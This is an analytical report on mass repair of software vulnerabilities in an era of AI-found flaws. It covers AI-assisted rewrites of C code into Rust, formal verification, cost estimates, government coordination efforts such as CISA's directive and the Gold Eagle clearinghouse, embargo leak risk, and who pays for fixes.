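Sumner had up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working on Bun at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, and the finished program had to pass Bun's tests, which make over a million checks. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the same work.

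Anthropic owns Bun, so it had an interest in the project's success. But the software company Prisma also found that the Rust version behaved better in its service than the old version did, though it warned that people still had to audit the unsafe code. By Bun's own count, the rewrite fixed 128 old bugs. The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August, according to Willison (2026), and two weeks later *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed another 202 issues, though many of these may be unrelated to the rewrite.

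The time to a stable release is more informative than the 11 days. The release came 14 weeks after Sumner merged the new code, partly because the team also added features. In December 2025 a Microsoft engineer, Galen Hunt, set a goal of one engineer converting a million lines in a month. Bun's conversion exceeded that rate during the 11 days, but averaged about 150,000 lines a month over the whole period to release. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that AI lets a few engineers modernise programs of several million lines in months. Bun's conversion shows that the code can be written that fast, at least where the tests are excellent.

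InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub's project went more gradually, in 128 sets of changes that people reviewed. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Because TypeScript already prevents most memory errors, this project is better evidence of the cost of rewriting than of its security benefits. Willison (2026) reports that Ladybird's developer could compare the old and new output byte for byte, which made mistakes much easier to find.

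These successes still cover only a tiny part of the world's code. Botmonster Tech puts Rust at 0.39% of the Linux kernel in late 2026. Microsoft has converted small parts of Windows but has no plan to rewrite the whole system. Hunt later described the million-line goal as part of a research project.

### Can a proof replace testing?

In formal verification, someone specifies exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code always does it. Unlike tests, which cover only chosen inputs, a proof can cover every possible input. The company Runtime Verification took a Linux component that reads data from outside the kernel, rewrote it in Rust, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that it is safe on all inputs, among other properties.

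AI can now do part of this work. *Heimdall* describes a system in which AI translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. A translation counts as a success only if the system can prove it matches the original. Hassnain surveyed 34 AI translators and found that only Heimdall had tested its own checker on translations known to be wrong.

That precaution matters because a faulty set-up can make a proof worthless. In another system, VERT, a formal checker approved 21 functions that Hassnain found to be wrong. A mistake in the set-up kept the checker from reaching the comparison it was supposed to verify.

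Somebody also has to choose the right property to prove. A proof that the preview library never reads outside its own memory doesn't show that the hospital is displaying the right patient's picture. If the old program is the specification, a perfect translation keeps its logic errors. In one library, Hassnain had to count the Rust version as defective because it gave the right answer and the original C did not.

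### What would 100 million lines cost?

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American research institute, proposed converting 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust before 2030. That is about three times the size of the Linux kernel. *The Great Refactor* (2025) asks for $100 million, or $1 a line. A daily.dev summary of a later magazine article still lists funding among the project's challenges.

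The table gives a rough estimate for that amount of code. Only the first two rows use reported costs, and the second also assumes that a typical test project had 1,000 lines. The assumptions in the other rows are invented.

| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI translation and repair | 31 cents a line, as for Bun | $31 million |
| AI-written tests | 1.3 cents a line, from Intel's experiment | $1.3 million |
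| Human review | 200 lines an hour, at $100 an hour | $50 million |
| Certification | 5% of the lines, at $50 each | $250 million |
| Installation | 100,000 organisations, 40 hours each at $100 an hour | $400 million |
| Total | | About $730 million |

Translation accounts for only about 4% of this total, so free translation would barely reduce it. IFP's budget would roughly cover the first three rows. The review alone would take 500,000 hours, or more than 270 years of full-time work for one person, and the reviewers would have to know Rust well.

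Estimates of the cost of a rewrite without AI vary widely. Wallach cites an industry figure of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. But if Sumner's three engineers cost $250,000 each for the year, rewriting Bun by hand would have cost about $1.40 a line. The industry figure may include much more than writing the code, and Bun's engineers would have started with excellent tests. AI's clearest advantage in Bun's case was speed, since nobody had to stop other development for a year.

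IFP expects the $100 million project to save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million on average, and that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, for an average total of $27,000 per vulnerability. If 70% are memory-safety flaws, the 100 million lines would have to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one per thousand lines, to produce that saving. Mature libraries may contain fewer, which would reduce the saving, but a single flaw in a widely shared library can lead to many break-ins, which would increase it.

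### Objections to a worldwide rewrite

Like a patch, a rewrite can remove behaviour that people rely on even though it was never promised. Most of Bun's 19 new bugs came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. For example, the old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text, while the Rust version crashed. Thorough tests find many of these differences, and AI can write more tests. But if AI derives the expected results from the old program, the tests will treat that program's mistakes as correct.

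The libraries most in need of help may be the hardest to convert well. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists a motivated engineer who knew the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests among the things that made Bun's rewrite possible. Many neglected libraries probably have neither. IFP wants to start with libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation.

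A rewrite can also duplicate work. Gergely says developers traditionally spend months on a new version while colleagues keep changing the old one, so the new version never quite catches up. An 11-day conversion largely avoids this for a program with one owner. But some users of a shared library will keep the C version for years, and somebody has to fix flaws in both versions. If the library's two volunteer maintainers don't know Rust, they may also be unable to maintain the new version. Sumner tried to avoid this problem by making Bun's Rust code closely resemble the old code, and left most of the tidying for later.

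New code brings new security flaws. An AI-assisted audit of existing Rust code, which Openwall (2026) published in August, confirmed 63 bugs by reproducing them. Defenders can reply that they can run such audits before release, and that the old C contains memory errors as well as logic errors. This is a good argument for converting a library with a long record of memory flaws, but a weaker one for replacing code whose main problem is bad access rules.

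Better AI does least to answer the objection about installation, because a rewrite reaches machines by the same slow route as a patch, if it reaches them at all. IFP acknowledges that slow updating would remain a bottleneck. But a successful rewrite would reduce the number of urgent updates afterwards. If the old preview library needed six emergency patches a year and the Rust version made four of them unnecessary, the hospital would eventually save as much work as the difficult installation took.

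Some code can't be rewritten entirely in safe Rust. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that software controlling hardware directly needs unsafe operations, and that Rust may not support some older processors at all. About 4% of the Rust code in both Android and Bun is in unsafe sections. In Android, even unsafe Rust seems to have fewer flaws per line than C or C++, perhaps because reviewers check it more carefully.

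### Rewriting less

Rewriting only the most exposed code is cheaper. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside, and says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of CVEs in C and C++ programs. Google has already replaced Chromium's parsers for a common picture format, web fonts and one type of data file with Rust versions. If parsers made up a tenth of the 100 million lines, translating, testing and reviewing them would cost about $8 million, compared with $82 million for all the code.

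Google has also used AI to convert giflib, a real image library, to Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version ran as fast as the old one, but that people still had to supervise the AI.

Removing code that nobody uses can take even less work, since developers then don't have to convert, review or patch it. If the hospital views only two picture formats, the viewer company could leave out the code for the other 20. But it is hard to know that nobody needs a format. One that staff open once a year, for old records, could look unused for months.

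Developers can also divide a program into isolated parts. The viewer could run the preview library in a separate process that receives one picture, returns a small image and has no access to patient records or the network. An attacker who took over the library would need a second flaw to reach anything else. This isolation would also limit the damage from some logic errors, which Rust can't do. But passing data between the parts takes time, and an old program whose parts all share the same data may need extensive changes first. Isolation can't protect data that the exposed part needs for its work. In a web server, a separate process could have kept the private key safe from Heartbleed, but not the passwords that the exposed process was handling.

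Other protections require no rewriting. Android's hardened memory manager, which surrounds large blocks of memory with guard areas, would have made the one known memory flaw in Android's Rust code unexploitable. Some new processors can detect many memory errors as they happen, although Wallach asks what to do about all the old computers. Fil-C, which adds memory checks to existing C programs, works on ordinary computers, but *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) quotes estimates that it needs up to four times the processing and three to six times the memory.

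Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed protections and found the best evidence for established methods of secure design and the least for protections that rely on AI. Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, expects parts of operating systems and shared libraries to stay in C and C++ even after a "big rewrite", so developers would still need to isolate that code.

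## Who could coordinate a worldwide repair effort, and who would pay?

No organisation has the authority to run a worldwide repair campaign. Several hold part of what one would need.

| What a campaign needs | Who has it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A shared list of priorities | US agencies keep the most widely used lists | Staff to keep up, and other countries' priorities |
| Early warning for people who can write fixes | Whoever finds the flaw decides whom to tell | An agreed order for telling people |
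| A timetable | Finders set deadlines for vendors | A date for operators to install fixes |
| Power to compel | Governments, mostly over their own agencies and markets | Power over operators everywhere |
| Money | Large companies pay for their own repairs | Money for volunteers and small operators |

### Deciding what to fix first

The CVE catalogue is the closest thing to a shared list of software flaws. MITRE, a non-profit, runs it with US government funding, and its contract came within a day of expiring in April 2025. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that the scare served as a "fire drill" for US lawmakers, and warns that banks' defences would suffer badly if the catalogue collapsed or split. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its own database in May 2025. This gives Europe a fallback, but the two databases could describe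 the same flaw differently.

Operators often can't tell from a CVE record how urgent a flaw is. Until April 2026, the US standards institute NIST tried to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every record in its National Vulnerability Database (NIST, 2026). Its staff completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. They now concentrate on flaws that attackers already use and on software that NIST considers critical. At the 2025 pace, they would complete about 3,500 records a month, roughly a fifth of the number that appeared in October 2026.

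CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is much shorter, but it includes a flaw only after an attack. In June, CISA (2026) therefore required federal agencies to set priorities using broader criteria: whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must check whether anyone has already broken in.

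At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. A worldwide campaign could use a similar rule, but a central body couldn't apply it for everyone. The same flaw can be urgent on a public website and unimportant on a disconnected machine, and only the operator knows which machines are connected.

### Who can order a repair?

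| Rule or guidance | Who must follow it | Main requirement | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's June directive | US federal civilian agencies | Fix the most dangerous flaws within three days | 7 December 2026 for the deadlines |
| FedRAMP's new rules | Companies selling certified cloud services to the US government | Find and fix flaws on similar timelines | 7 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of most connected products sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
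| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same companies | Fix flaws without delay, usually for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
| China's disclosure rules | Makers of network products in China | Report flaws to a ministry within two days | 1 September 2021 |
| Britain's patch wave guidance | Nobody, as it is advice | Prepare for a large number of fixes | May 2026 |

Only the two American rules in this table set dates for installing fixes. CISA can't extend its directive to hospitals or power companies. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," CISA official Chris Butera said, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

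CISA is also short of staff. It lost about a third of its roughly 3,400 employees during 2025 and still had no permanent director in November 2026. The White House was reorganising its own cybersecurity staff after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

A government can also set patching rules for the companies it buys from. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, had planned to make its new patching rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the start date forward to 7 December 2026. Companies that don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

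The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the widest reach because it applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. It allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It leaves out cars, aircraft and medical devices, which have their own rules. Makers must report exploited flaws even in older products, but the duty to fix flaws mostly covers products that reach the market after the main rules take effect. The maker of an old router may have to report an attack on it without having to fix the flaw. Another EU law, NIS2, requires important operators such as hospitals and power companies to manage flaws in their systems, but sets no general deadline for patching.

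Private organizations that find vulnerabilities set the closest thing to a worldwide timetable for writing fixes. When Project Zero or Anthropic gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, the deadline applies wherever the vendor is based, and the finder can enforce it by publishing the flaw. But publishing it can't force a hospital to install the fix, or give a project's two volunteer maintainers the time to write one.

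### Proposals and Gold Eagle

In June 2026 Melissa Hathaway called for a coordinated effort that included sustained investment in automated repair, according to the abstract on Schneier on Security. Hendrix and Faler report that at a House subcommittee hearing that month, Sandra Joyce of Google warned of "a deluge of vulnerabilities", and Jack Cable, who heads the security firm Corridor, said "we need a new path forward".

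The closest thing to a national campaign so far is Gold Eagle, an American clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, check the findings, prioritize repairs and help distribute patches. The White House launched it in July using the government's existing powers and resources, so it has no new authority to make companies fix anything (White House, 2026).

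Gold Eagle receives reports through a system run by CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who heads the consultancy Luta Security, says CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Moussouris also thinks the Treasury lacks the trust that researchers and maintainers have built with CERT/CC and CISA over decades. Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role.

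Dan Lorenc, who heads the software supplier Chainguard, doubts that people who find flaws will report them to Gold Eagle first, but he thinks the government could do a lot of good by telling operators about flaws and how to respond. Chainguard runs a private alternative, so Lorenc isn't neutral. Still, his suggestion makes sense because the government knows more than most companies about which industries hostile states are targeting. It could also tell factories how to protect machines they can't patch.

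Companies have also set up their own groups. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) counts at least five announced within two months: Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat), Athena (Chainguard), Akrites (the Linux Foundation), an alliance of financial firms, and one led by NVIDIA. Open-source projects need the help. The team behind OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed flaw, now gets about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. But each new group is another place where a finder might send a report, and Lorenc expects there to be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

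International cooperation has mostly consisted of advice. American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies issued joint guidance on disclosure in July, Inside Privacy reports. During the PHP emergency, the FBI, ENISA and Japan's prime minister issued warnings within about a day of the release, and British officials worked with OpenAI and other countries, according to McHugh and Burrows. Governments can evidently cooperate quickly on one flaw without a treaty. Agreeing on which countries' hospitals and power grids should get help first would be much harder.

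### More warning, more leaks

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Telling more organisations in advance lets more of them prepare, but any of them could leak the secret. If each organisation that knows has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it on any given day, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, where *n* is the number of organisations multiplied by the number of days.

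| Who knows, and for how long | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 20 organisations for 60 days | 11% |
| 200 organisations for 60 days | 70% |
| 20 organisations for 54 days, then 200 for six days | 20% |

Telling most organisations about a vulnerability late removes much of the risk of a leak, at least if they are all equally careful. This works well for a company like Cloudflare, which can prepare a filter in a few days, but badly for the maker of a hospital scanner, which may need months to test a fix. The companies that need the longest warning are the most dangerous to include, especially if there are many of them, because they must keep the secret longest. The PHP coalition had every reason to be careful, and its secret still got out two days early.

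Collecting unfixed flaws in one place creates another danger. Moussouris warns that attackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" by breaking into Gold Eagle's system. Governments don't always protect their own secrets well. Luta Security says CISA's access keys for Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months. In November, a cyber incident hit a bureau of the Treasury, the department that houses Gold Eagle, although Gold Eagle's reports go to the separate system at Carnegie Mellon.

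Companies may also worry about what a government will do with the flaws they report. The NSA, which helped to set up Gold Eagle, does spying as well as defence, and unfixed flaws can be used for spying. Chinese companies have similar reasons to worry about their own government, and less freedom to choose whom they tell. Mosk explains that the 2021 rules bar them from sharing details of a flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's vendor. After an Alibaba engineer reported Log4Shell to Log4j's maintainers in 2021, China's technology ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

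A single worldwide database of unfixed flaws is unrealistic because Chinese companies couldn't legally contribute to one abroad, and few American companies would trust one in China. It would be easier for people who find flaws to keep reporting them directly to vendors while governments shared priorities and finished patches.

Even that requires companies to feel safe sharing what they know. Shane Barney, a former US government security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that industry participation could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. A US law that protects companies from liability when they share threat information expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Banks and utilities want it extended until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Congress passed similar protections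 for the year 2000 repairs.

### Who should get the best models first?

AI companies now influence who gets early warning, because whoever has the best model first can find flaws before anyone else. Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. Under a voluntary arrangement in Trump's order, AI companies could let the US government use a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and choose those partners together with officials. In the order, Trump also asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate, but he rules out compulsory licences for releasing models.

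Restricting a model at first gives defenders time. In a US government test of how well models build exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models available in June. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have gained that ability on the same day as defenders. The companies that got early access also make software that people use worldwide, so when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Kenya and a factory in China can install the fix too.

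But that argument doesn't cover software made by companies outside the programme. Businesses in many countries use Lenovo computers and Huawei network equipment, and a flaw in either could let an attacker into the systems of a company that did have access. Smaller countries are also at a disadvantage. The June expansion of Glasswing reached organisations in more than 15 countries, which still left out most of the world. Independent researchers were excluded too, although they partly made up for the gap by shifting to software that the partners weren't searching.

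Access to a model also helps only if somebody can repair the flaws it finds. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks with access to the best models had found flaws they were "not equipped to fix". A skilled person to help with repairs may help a volunteer project more than a model subscription would.

The case for restricting access to a model is strongest in the first few months. Once attackers can download a comparable model, as they arguably could by August with GLM 5.3, keeping the original from honest defenders does little good. Until then, an AI company can search other people's software for vulnerabilities and send them only the results, as Anthropic does for open-source projects. It could do the same for small countries and device makers if they trusted it with their code.

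### Why the people who benefit don't pay

Suppose finding and fixing the serious flaws in the picture-preview library would cost $20,000 and save 10,000 companies an average of $50 each in losses. The work would save $500,000 in total, but no single company would spend $20,000 to save $50. Each can hope that another will pay. If none does, the job falls to the two volunteers, who receive none of the savings.

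Operators have a similar problem. A school that replaces an old router pays the whole bill, but the replacement protects both the school and strangers whom attackers might have targeted through the old router.

The sums that companies and governments have committed are very unequal:

| Who pays | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and Red Hat | $5 billion | Lightwell, which mainly serves Red Hat's business customers |
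| Anthropic | Up to $100 million | Use of its models by Glasswing members |
| Anthropic | $4 million | Donations to open-source security organisations |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | More than €20 million by late 2024 | Maintaining about 60 open-source technologies |
| US government | Existing budgets | Gold Eagle |

If Anthropic had divided its $4 million equally among the 680 projects it has sent reports to, each would have received about $5,900, perhaps enough for two or three weeks of a skilled programmer's time. Lightwell is much larger, but people who aren't Red Hat customers will benefit only if its fixes also reach the original projects. For comparison, the US government spent $8.38 billion repairing its own systems for the year 2000.

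**Liability** could make vendors pay for the harm their flaws cause, but American software licences usually exclude most of this liability. A revised EU directive is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes software companies liable, even without proof of negligence, if a defect injures someone, damages their property or destroys their private data. A missing security update can count as a defect. Volunteers who give their software away are exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is not, so the viewer company would have a reason to help the preview library's maintainers. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital couldn't recover its own losses. The directive also doesn't cover the old products that a repair campaign would mostly target.

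**Insurance** can give operators a financial reason to patch. Chubb, for example, introduced a clause giving customers 45 days to fix a published flaw, after which they bear a growing share of any loss it causes. But insurers depend on most customers not having losses at the same time, and a flaw in a shared component can hit thousands of them at once. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies. Insurers would probably also try to limit what they pay in a worldwide software emergency.

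**Procurement** works faster than liability, as FedRAMP showed. Suppliers pay for the repairs at first, though they may later raise their prices. Procurement requirements reach only companies that want the buyer's business. Many cloud companies run a separate service for the US government, so their other customers may not get the same protection.

**Public funding** is the only one of these that can easily reach volunteers, abandoned software and hospitals that can't afford new equipment. But countries can also wait for each other to pay, because if Germany pays to repair a library, every other country gets the fix for free. Trump's order directed officials to look for existing grant money for people developing better ways to find vulnerabilities with AI, but made no similar provision for the maintainers who have to fix them.
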